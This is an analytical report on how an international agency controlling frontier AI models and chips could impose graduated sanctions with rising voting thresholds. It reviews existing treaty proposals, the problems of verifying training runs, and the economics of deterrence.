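# Graduated sanctions for an international AI agency: stepwise access restrictions and rising voting thresholds

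## What the agency would control and what its sanctions would be

A group of states would set up an agency to control access to frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and to the specialised chips that train and run them. The agency would enforce its rules with graduated sanctions. An offender might face closer inspection for a minor breach, and could lose most of its computing power for a grave and continuing one. Each harsher sanction would need more votes, perhaps a bare majority for the mildest and near unanimity for the most severe.

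No such agency exists, and no published proposal appears to set out in full both the graduated penalties and the rising majorities needed to impose them. Writers on AI governance have proposed licensing, inspection and control of chips. The rising majorities come from older institutions unrelated to AI. This report combines the two in an illustrative example, a council with 15 votes and four steps of sanctions.

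### Chips, models and access

Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. To train a frontier model, a developer processes a very large body of data on thousands of chips for weeks or months, while a program adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, means using the weights to compute an answer to a question. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but a service with millions of users still needs large data centres.

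A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer. Most customers of a frontier company have only hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model on the provider's computers, and the provider can refuse the next request. An agency could therefore end hosted access in an afternoon if the provider cooperated, but it could not recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Some developers publish their weights. Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to the Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, and rules that bind only Western developers do not reach them.

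Chips are easier to withhold than data or algorithms. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives five reasons for building a system of checks around compute. First, frontier models need it, and the amount used in training had roughly doubled every six months over a decade. Second, large data centres are hard to hide. Third, inspectors can count chips and measure what they do. Fourth, a single company, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so controls need the cooperation of relatively few firms. Fifth, compute is "excludable", because chips are physical objects and their holder can keep others from using them, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. The Board was writing about verification, the checking of claims about AI development, and mentioned enforcement only briefly. Excludability matters most for sanctions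 because it makes it possible to deny a violator compute, whereas the visibility of data centres only helps an agency notice a violation.

Concentration also determines whose cooperation the agency would need. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Without the United States, the agency could withhold little of the computing power already in use, though it might still influence the supply of new chips if Taiwan cooperated. If the United States did take part, the agency would depend on American officials and companies to carry out most of its harsher decisions, including any against the United States.

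### Whom the agency could sanction

Suppose a company with headquarters in one country rents a data centre in a second and trains a model there above an agreed limit. The agency could act against the company, the home state that failed to supervise it, or the state that hosted the training run. The Scientific Advisory Board warned that developers can rent capacity in other jurisdictions in this way to get around checks that track where chips are located or shipped.

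Member states are the easiest to sanction because they have accepted the agency's rules, admit its inspectors, and receive benefits that the other members can suspend. But members can also leave, and a government that expects a severe sanction has a reason to leave early.

A state that never joined can hardly violate rules it hasn't accepted, and the agency has no inspectors on its territory. Members can still refuse to sell it chips, rent it compute or serve it models. The United States already does some of this to China on its own authority. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said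 in the same report that China could buy nothing better than Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, and then only under licence. He added that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was building its own supply of chips. Bessent thought the Chinese industry was "probably many years behind", though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. Whether or not he is right, his account shows that a refusal to sell hurts the target only while it has no other source, and gives it a strong reason to find one.

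Companies have no vote and do not sign treaties, so an agency would normally reach one through the law of a state or through the firm that rents it chips. A sanction on a single company lets universities and hospitals in the same country keep their computers, but it may miss the party responsible. If a government ordered the training run or knowingly allowed it, that government could still give the work to another firm after the company was cut off.

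### Owning, licensing or inspecting

How quickly a sanction takes hold depends on what the agency itself controls.

An agency could own compute. The Scientific Advisory Board mentioned neutral data centres, which rival states would jointly build and guard, as places for sensitive work that each side wants to check. The Board had verification in mind, but if frontier training took place only in such centres, the agency's own staff could end a user's access without waiting for a national regulator. The agency would still depend partly on states, because a data centre's host government can cut the power or send in the police.

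A licensing agency owns no chips but decides who may use them in large quantities. In the version the Board described, a developer would notify its host government, or an international body that states had designated, before training a highly capable model. The compute provider would check that notification before granting access to large-scale capacity. At first the rule would cover only large training runs. The sanction is the loss of the licence, and the provider enforces it. The Board judged this technically feasible but did not address the politics. Most of the difficulty is political, because a provider will turn away a paying customer only if the law of its own country requires it to.

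An agency that only inspects has less leverage, because it can only report its findings and leave its members to decide whether to act. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An essay in Regroup Playbook argues for a still lighter model, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which issues common technical standards and leaves enforcement to national regulators. Under this plan, governments would settle export controls and access to compute in bilateral deals and smaller coalitions, so the agency would have no compute to withhold. The essay objects to the nuclear model because AI is software that is easy to copy and share across borders, which makes nuclear-style verification nearly impossible. This is a serious objection to controlling model weights, but a much weaker one to controlling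 chips, which nobody can copy over the internet.

### A council of fifteen and four steps

The hypothetical agency in this illustration licenses large-scale compute and inspects data centres, and member states must carry out its decisions. It is governed by a council of 15 members, each with one vote and no veto. The council can impose sanctions in four steps, each adding to those before it.

| Step | What the target loses | What it keeps |
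|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benefits of membership, such as technical help; inspectors also come more often | All its models and compute |
| 2 | Access to the newest frontier models | Older models, its existing chips and its own training runs |
| 3 | New chips, and permission for large training runs | Existing chips, for running models and for ordinary work |
| 4 | General compute | Whatever the council exempts or cannot reach |

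General compute means computing power for ordinary purposes, including running existing AI services, as distinct from training frontier models. Step 4 is therefore much harsher than step 3, which only stops a country from building the next model, because it affects the country's banks, hospitals and anyone else whose daily work depends on data centres.

A finding, the formal decision that a violation took place, comes before any sanction. The council could make the finding under one voting rule and choose the penalty under another, or it could leave the finding to a court or a technical panel.

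The voting threshold is the number of votes in favour that a decision needs, and a supermajority is any threshold above a bare majority. If 15 members have one vote each and a decision needs *k* votes, any 16 − *k* members can stop it by voting against, abstaining or staying away. Such a group is called a blocking minority. It takes eight members to block a decision at a threshold of 8 (a bare majority), six at 10 (two thirds) and four at 12 (four fifths). The central trade-off in the design is that each vote added to the threshold makes it harder for a hostile majority to punish an innocent state, but also lets a group one member smaller protect an offender.

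Equal votes are a simplification, because a country with three quarters of the world's largest AI machines would be unlikely to accept the same vote as a country with none. Assuming equal votes shows what the thresholds do before differences in power and money are taken into account.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

Governments are a long way from agreeing to any of this. What they have discussed is standards, testing and the reporting of incidents.

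The closest thing to an official starting point is a declaration that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, signed it at the launch, as did the president of the European Commission. They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The text contains no sanctions, and the strongest power it proposes is convening a meeting. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, nonetheless compared the institution to the IAEA, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Regroup Playbook counted more than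 30 countries backing the declaration by November. The United States, China and India were not among the original signatories.

At the UN Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express column. IPS Journal quotes him as telling the Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's preferred name for AI). At home, the administration's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence, according to Tanner and colleagues. Yet the administration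 withholds chips from China, so it objects mainly to an international body deciding who gets compute, and much less to governments denying access to it.

Scientists have asked for more than governments have offered. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough. The body would set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026), which relays Reuters. In Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies made further pledges, to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents, according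 to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

China is preparing its own institution. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. If it grew into a rival supplier of models and chips, a state sanctioned by one body could turn to the other.

The talks between Washington and Beijing, though modest, are therefore important to the whole design. Officials of the two countries discussed AI in New York on 20 September, as Reuters reported in *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Days later the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and a channel for communicating about incidents. In the official statements reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next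 exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026". A Chinese account of the agenda, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists a shared grading of AI risks and rules for reporting incidents, including what to do about a side that fails to report. This last item is the closest the two powers are known to have come to the subject of penalties. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that he thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

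Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The US-China AI dialogue was to be a separate session. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave its date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described it as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue took place.

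## How current AI proposals treat violations

Researchers outside government have gone much further than the diplomats. Several have published designs for international control of AI, and a few have drafted treaty articles on what happens to a party that breaks the rules. Anyone drafting such an article has to decide who rules that a violation has occurred, what the violator loses, and how many votes it takes to impose that penalty.

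Current AI proposals differ on what counts as a violation. Their limits are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. One proposal would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while another would let countries train freely up to 10²⁷, a thousand times more.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed enforcement articles come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets the 10²⁴ limit and would require approval for any run above 10²². The limit is strict even by 2025 standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Owners of any group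 of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

An executive council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. All its "proactive" decisions would need consensus. A technical body would track chips and check how their owners use them day to day, and either council member could veto this body's decisions.

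Disputes follow a tight timetable. A party that suspects another notifies it, and the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation fails to settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to adjudicate. It can also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, which the council must approve by consensus and the host must admit within 24 hours. Once the council finds a violation, it has four listed responses:

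- require extra monitoring or restrictions on AI activities;
- require the violator to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend that parties take "protective actions", which can include force.

The four responses run roughly from mild to severe, but the council need not start with the mildest, and the article doesn't specify which response fits which kind of violation. The same consensus rule applies to all four. This leaves a great deal to the council's judgement, because the article covers violations as different as a government punishing a whistleblower and a government running a secret data centre.

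The definitions also require the parties to assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. This removes one ground for leniency, because a laboratory that miscounted its operations starts under the same presumption as one that hid its chips.

A government that discovers an oversized run on its own territory faces a gentler procedure. It must report and halt the run, and the technical body decides whether the run may resume. The technical body can also pause an approved run if monitoring reveals worrying behaviour. In an emergency, its director-general can tighten the general limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. None of these measures requires a formal finding against anyone. Much everyday enforcement would probably happen at this level, through inspectors withholding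 permission. American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve a run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it could begin.

The council requires consensus between its two members, the United States and China. If a finding counts as a "proactive" decision, which seems the natural reading, each could block any finding against itself. Neither the article on the council nor the one on disputes requires an accused member to stand aside. Other countries have no vote, and the two members can take away their hardware by agreeing with each other.

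### Force without a vote

Scher and colleagues avoid the veto by giving the harshest powers to each party separately. Under their Article XII, a single state may take protective actions if it has credible evidence that anyone, including a government, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. It could sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The council reviews the action only afterwards. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression.

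The article's order of escalation is the closest any of these proposals comes to a real sequence of steps. A state should first try milder means, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Force is a last resort and must be necessary and proportionate. The attacking state must publish a statement of its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

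The draft's weak point is its exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The draft is premised on the danger possibly arriving very fast, so a government that wanted to strike early could claim urgency in almost any case. The later review would also do little to restrain the strongest states, since China and the United States could presumably each block a ruling that its own strike was disproportionate.

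This is the reverse of a council whose thresholds rise with the penalty, since extra monitoring requires both great powers to agree but an airstrike requires no one else's agreement. The serious argument for this arrangement is that if one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, a veto over the last step could be fatal. Scher and colleagues add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and that spelling out the power at least lets the treaty attach conditions to it. The argument depends on its premise, though, and anyone who thinks extinction is much less likely has to weigh that risk against the certain harm of a mistaken strike, before which the draft guarantees the victim no hearing.

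A government could not escape these measures by withdrawing. It would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face protective actions after it left.

### Fifteen seats and a bare majority

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same articles on disputes, protective actions and withdrawal as this text, but completely different voting rules. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected with regard to geography. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto.

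A challenge inspection needs a majority of this council, as does every decision for which the draft sets no special rule, including finding a violation and choosing the response. With all 15 members present, eight could therefore find a country in violation, and the same eight could order extra monitoring or take its hardware. The general voting rule doesn't specify whether the majority is of those present. If it is, six votes would be enough when only the quorum of ten attends.

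The council needs a two-thirds vote to appoint or dismiss the agency's head, or to exempt an activity such as medical AI or self-driving cars from the training limits. Relaxing a rule is therefore harder than punishing a country for breaking it. The supermajority protects the ban, instead of protecting accused countries as it would under rising thresholds. This is reasonable if the drafters mainly fear a weakened ban, but a country with eight hostile governments on the council would have little protection. The version by Scher and colleagues, which has two vetoes, is far closer to what the United States or China might sign.

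The *Tentative Draft* includes a disclosure rule worth copying. The agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it determines that a run broke the treaty. It must then give all parties enough information to judge for themselves whether a violation occurred. A small country asked to join in a sanction would therefore not have to rely only on the word of a great power's intelligence service.

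### Good standing

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that countries jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join by buying a share. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. MacAskill calls the plan work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

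The main enforcement device concerns countries that stay outside. A non-member is in good standing if it meets two conditions. It must verifiably not have tried to train a model above the limit without permission, and it must not have committed cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return it receives:

- a share of the profits, from the 10% of equity that the project reserves for countries in good standing (half divided equally among them and half by population);
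- the right to buy hosted access to models that the project chooses to open up;
- the right to trade in new products developed by AI;
- a promise that AI will not be used to violate its sovereignty or persecute people on its soil;
- a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable.

A country that loses good standing loses all of these together, and the project shuts it out of AI-related trade.

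Under this rule, a non-member either keeps all the benefits or loses them all, so one oversized training run has the same consequence as a campaign of cyberattacks. The benefits also differ greatly in importance. A country can manage without a share of the profits, but if it loses the promise about sovereignty, it has reason to fear attack and may respond by arming itself or hurrying to build its own AI. The project could easily withdraw the benefits one at a time, starting with the money and keeping the sovereignty promise in place, but the Forethought text includes no such sequence.

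Members can also buy frontier chips, receive profits in proportion to their investment and influence decisions. So there are three levels of access: members, outsiders in good standing and everyone else. These levels reflect how closely a country is involved in the project, though, and are not a series of penalties. An outsider that breaks the training limit drops straight to the lowest level.

The plan is much vaguer about how to treat a member that breaks the rules. The treaty text mentions enforcement of the project's agreements but does not list penalties. The passage on good standing uses "members" and "non-members" inconsistently, so it is unclear whether a member can lose its standing. Every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres, chiefly to guard against a takeover by the United States. The text includes few measures between switching off a data centre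 and doing nothing.

Votes are weighted by share of equity. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority and "major decisions" need two thirds. Major decisions include enforcement and whether a non-member is in good standing, so the lightest penalty needs as large a majority as the heaviest.

Forethought gives two versions of this rule. In the summary of the plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The draft treaty in the appendix omits that condition. This matters because the United States would hold 52% of the equity. Under the summary's rule, it would also have to persuade at least five other founding governments, however little they had invested.

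Neither version specifies whether a country has standing by default when its standing is disputed. If removing a country takes a two-thirds vote, a minority can shield an offender, but if confirming that it qualifies takes two thirds, the same minority can shut out a country that has done nothing wrong. The summary suggests that standing follows from a country's agreement to stop training frontier models, which favours the first reading. A final treaty would have to state which rule applies.

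### Withholding chips

The simplest sanction is refusing to sell AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency to set safety standards and monitor whether states follow them. Under an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, participants would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country whose regulation of frontier AI the agency had not certified. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that comply with IAEA safeguards. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, where the key chip companies are based, would have to take part.

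The penalty is narrow, since Belfield and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. For the council of fifteen, the penalty would be part of step 3.

A suspension of chip supplies also gets harsher the longer it lasts. Belfield argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile these chips because each generation is soon out of date. If that is right, a three-month suspension does a country very little harm, while a three-year suspension makes it lose its place at the frontier, without anyone voting for a second, heavier sanction. Participants could reassess once the country complied, so the penalty is reversible in principle, although the lost years of development would be harder to restore.

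The condition is pass or fail, and a state that never joined gets the same treatment as one that joined and cheated. Belfield expects countries to resent the agreement as they do the nuclear treaty, for dividing them into those allowed a dangerous technology and those denied it. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might object. He also expects friction with China, though he argued in 2024 that the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access that American export controls denied.

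Two of his suggestions would allow finer gradations. Exporters could sell chips with limited networking to a state they did not fully trust. Companies there could use the chips individually but could not join them into the large clusters needed for frontier training. National regulators would halt a training run that broke the rules, and could punish the laboratory and the data centre according to how much each was at fault. His outline of the chip agreement includes no voting rule for deciding that a state has failed to comply.

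Better hardware controls might reduce the number of cases that reach a vote. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls to stop training runs above an agreed size. It divides enforcement into proactive and reactive measures. Proactive measures block violations in advance, for example through a limit built into a chip or a licence that a company needs to use it. Reactive measures, such as seizing illicit chips or fining a data centre, follow a violation. The paper compares this division to income tax, which employers withhold from wages before the tax office pursues any arrears.

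Only the reactive part counts as sanctions in the sense used here. A built-in limit applies to everyone, so nobody has to prove a violation or assemble a majority against the violator. The agency would still need sanctions for anyone who got around the limit. The hardware is also some way off, since Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that mechanisms requiring modified chips are among those not yet ready for use.

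### Graduated, or inside and outside?

Most of these designs classify a country as either in or out. Under the two superintelligence drafts, only parties may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The *Tentative Draft* presumes that the agency will approve chip sales between parties and refuse sales to anyone else. Good standing and chip certification are also yes-or-no conditions.

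These proposals treat insiders and outsiders very differently for a sensible reason. The main worry is a country that stays outside and races ahead, and a large gap in treatment gives every government a strong reason to join. Forethought presents good standing as an incentive for countries that don't want to join the project to meet minimal safety standards anyway. But a rule designed to draw countries in is a poor guide to how to respond when a member files a report late or exceeds a limit by a tenth.

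The superintelligence drafts graduate their sanctions to some extent, listing responses of different severity and generally putting economic pressure before force. They also require each government to punish researchers who do forbidden work in proportion to the severity of the violation. The drafts are less clear that a state brought before the council would be punished proportionately.

None of the three drafts with a voting rule requires a larger majority for more severe sanctions. Forethought's split between ordinary and major decisions comes closest, but it classifies decisions by subject and puts all enforcement in one class.

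| Proposal | Who decides | What the violator can lose | Order of responses | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: council responses | Council of the United States and China | Freedom from extra monitoring; AI hardware; whatever sanctions withdraw | Listed from mild to severe, but the council may start anywhere | Consensus |
| Scher and colleagues: protective actions | Any single party | Chips or data centres, by sabotage, seizure or attack | After milder measures, except in emergencies | None beforehand; the council reviews later |
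| *Tentative Draft*: council responses | Council of 15 | The same as under the council of two | The same | Bare majority |
| Forethought | Governments with a stake in the project | Profits, hosted access, AI trade and the sovereignty promise (non-members) | All at once | Two thirds of votes; the summary adds two thirds of founding members |
| Belfield | The agency certifies; exporting states refuse the sale | New state-of-the-art chips | One penalty, open to reassessment | No rule in the outline |

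## Grading violations and why penalties rise in steps

A government breaks the agency's rules whether it files a report three weeks late or hides a hundred thousand chips. The fifteen-member council needs to grade violations more finely than the superintelligence drafts do, and it needs someone to establish what happened before it decides how to respond.

### Four violations and the evidence they leave

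The classification below is an illustration, ordered from the least to the most serious violation.

| Violation | Main evidence | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late report | The date on the report | Overworked officials or an unclear rule |
| Training run slightly over the limit | Records of how many chips ran, how fast and for how long | A mistake in counting operations |
| Refused inspection | The refusal | Military or commercial secrets at the site |
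| Concealed large run | Missing chips, unexplained chip use, testimony from staff | Bad records, if missing chips are the only evidence |

A late report is easy to prove, but a slight overrun is hard to prove because an inspector has to estimate the operations by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they reached. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. A thousand of them, working at 40% of that speed, would need 29 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the superintelligence drafts. At 45%, they would exceed it by an eighth in the same time. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the dates exactly could therefore still be unsure whether a violation had occurred.

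Better records would reduce the doubt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and a verifier checks it by rerunning some of the declared work in another data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted data centre "a tall order".

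The seriousness of a gap in chip-hour records depends on the compute limit. If inspectors could not account for 1% of the chip-hours in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the gap would equal a thousand chips working full time. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month, but would take about 79 years to reach the 10²⁷ limit in Forethought's plan. A strict limit therefore requires either much more intrusive record-keeping or accepting much more doubt about who has broken it.

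Refusing an inspection doesn't prove that a government is hiding a violation. An article on AI verification in War on the Rocks explains why an innocent government might refuse. The same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and an inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power. But if the agency excused every refusal on these grounds, a guilty government would always refuse. The agency could offer a less intrusive visit first and treat the refusal as a violation if the government rejects that too.

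The hardest violation to detect is a large training run that a government conceals. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards, because secret data centres may be hard to find and a violator could spread one run over several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in. Outside measurements, such as power consumption, are less useful against a state trying to disguise what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. A witness may also be able to tell the agency whether an overrun was deliberate, which it cannot learn by counting chips.

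Intent should probably affect the grade, though relying on it is risky. A technical body can measure an overrun to within some margin, but members judging intent may be tempted to excuse their allies. The agency could instead use observable conduct, such as whether the government reported the overrun itself, whether it stopped when told, and whether it altered the records.

### Facts before votes

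The council could settle the facts itself, but one advantage of a technical body is that it could better protect secrets. A laboratory will not want 15 governments reading its training logs, and would more readily show them to a small professional staff under strict rules. The War on the Rocks article proposes a jointly governed technical secretariat that would receive only narrowly specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access to a site when something looked wrong. The inspected country would be able to check what the staff had collected, kept and disclosed. The article concedes that it is conjecture whether any system could manage this against a determined state.

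The second advantage is that members find it harder to overlook an ally's violation when they vote. Without a published estimate, a government that doesn't want to cut off an ally's chips can persuade itself that the ally's training run stayed within the limit. Once a technical body has published an estimate with its margin of error, that government has to argue openly for leniency. It may still succeed, but the record of what happened remains for the next case.

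A technical body cannot remove all doubt, however, and the history of nuclear testing shows that governments end up deciding how much doubt is tolerable. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven.

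Experts thought that unidentified tremors might produce as many as 100 requests for inspection a year, even counting only those as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*. But the number of inspections each government proposed changed as they bargained. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and accused the West of wanting to send "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven.

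In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Wiesner told Kennedy that American officials had considered falling back to five or six inspections. He thought Khrushchev might be unable to go above three because of domestic politics. The Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko complained that the Americans still tied the number of inspections to the number of unidentified tremors, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. The Americans thought the whole purpose of inspections was to check such tremors.

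A simple calculation shows the difference between three and seven inspections. Suppose 100 unexplained tremors occur in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would catch at least one test 27% of the time, and seven would do so 53% of the time. Real inspectors would do better because they would visit the most suspicious sites. A seismologist can calculate these percentages, but whether a country can accept a 47% chance of missing all ten tests with seven inspections is a political judgement. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work. They never reached agreement, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

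An AI agency would have to choose a standard of proof in every disputed case unless its members settled on one in advance. The right standard depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *q* be the probability that the violation took place, *M* the harm from missing a real one and *W* the harm from a wrongful sanction. If the sanction would prevent the harm, it does more good than harm on average when *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *W*, or equivalently when *q* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). The council should therefore be at least 90% sure if a wrongful sanction would be nine times as harmful as a missed violation, but only 10% sure if the missed violation would be nine times as harmful.

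Extra inspections do an innocent country little harm, so a modest suspicion can justify step 1. Cutting off a country's general compute by mistake would be a disaster, so step 4 normally requires near certainty. A concealed frontier run is a harder case, because punishing an innocent country and failing to stop a real run could both be terrible. People who think the resulting model might kill everyone will want to act on much weaker evidence than people who don't.

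The technical body should tell the council how confident it is in each finding, rather than only whether a violation occurred, because the same report could be strong enough for step 1 and too weak for step 3. Members would still argue over the confidence level, but if they had fixed the standard for each step beforehand, they couldn't easily raise it to protect an ally or lower it to punish a rival.

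### Deterrence

Suppose a violation would be worth *G* to a government, the sanction would cost it *S*, and its chance of actually suffering the sanction is *p*. If it weighs only these things, it will comply when

*p* × *S* > *G*.

The chance *p* is easy to overestimate because inspectors have to detect the violation, the technical body has to prove it, the council has to vote for the sanction, and members have to carry it out. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, all four succeed only 24% of the time, so to deter a violation, the sanction has to take away more than four times what the violator would gain. A higher voting threshold makes the vote less likely to succeed. In laboratory games run by van Miltenburg and colleagues, players contributed less to a common fund when punishment needed a majority than when one player could impose it, and less still when it needed unanimity.

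The classic argument for raising penalties in steps is that a government facing the maximum penalty for a small violation has no reason to stop there. Economists call this marginal deterrence. The formula leaves it out, so taken alone it suggests that the agency should threaten step 4 for everything, since a larger *S* always deters more and a threat that works never has to be carried out. George Stigler introduced the phrase "marginal deterrence" in a 1970 paper, but Freakonomics' *Sir Thomas More* traces the idea back at least to the Italian criminologist Cesare Beccaria in the eighteenth century. Stigler's example was a thief who might as well steal $5,000 if he will lose his hand for stealing $5. Thomas More had argued in *Utopia* (1516) that hanging thieves encouraged them to murder their victims, since the penalty was no worse and a dead victim could not testify.

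To illustrate this for AI with invented numbers, suppose a slight overrun is worth 1 to a government, a large concealed run is worth 10, and each has a 30% chance of being sanctioned. If the penalty is 40 for both, the expected penalty is 12. This is more than either violation is worth, so a government that has done nothing wrong has reason to keep complying. But if one of its laboratories has already gone over the limit by mistake, the government faces an expected penalty of 12 whatever it does next. It can then gain another 9 by going on to the large run, without increasing its expected penalty.

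If the sanction for the slight overrun is only 5 and the sanction for the large run stays at 40, the expected sanction for the overrun is 1.5, still more than the overrun is worth. Going on to the large run would raise the expected sanction by 10.5 for a further gain of 9, so the government does better to stop at the overrun. In general, each more serious violation has to add more to the expected sanction than it adds to the gain. Uniform penalties would meet this condition if large violations were much easier to detect than small ones, but a concealed run is hard to find, so an agency shouldn't count on that.

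Lighter penalties for small violations also encourage governments to confess. With a uniform sanction of 40, a government that confesses to an overrun faces the full 40, while one that hides it faces 12 on average, so it will hide the overrun. If the sanction is instead 5 for a confessed overrun and 20 for a hidden one, the average sanction for hiding is 6, which makes confession the slightly lighter option. Polinsky and Steven Shavell's survey of the economics of law enforcement includes self-reporting and marginal deterrence among the extensions of the basic theory. The draft by Scher and colleagues discourages confession by presuming bad intent, but encourages it through a gentler procedure for self-reported runs.

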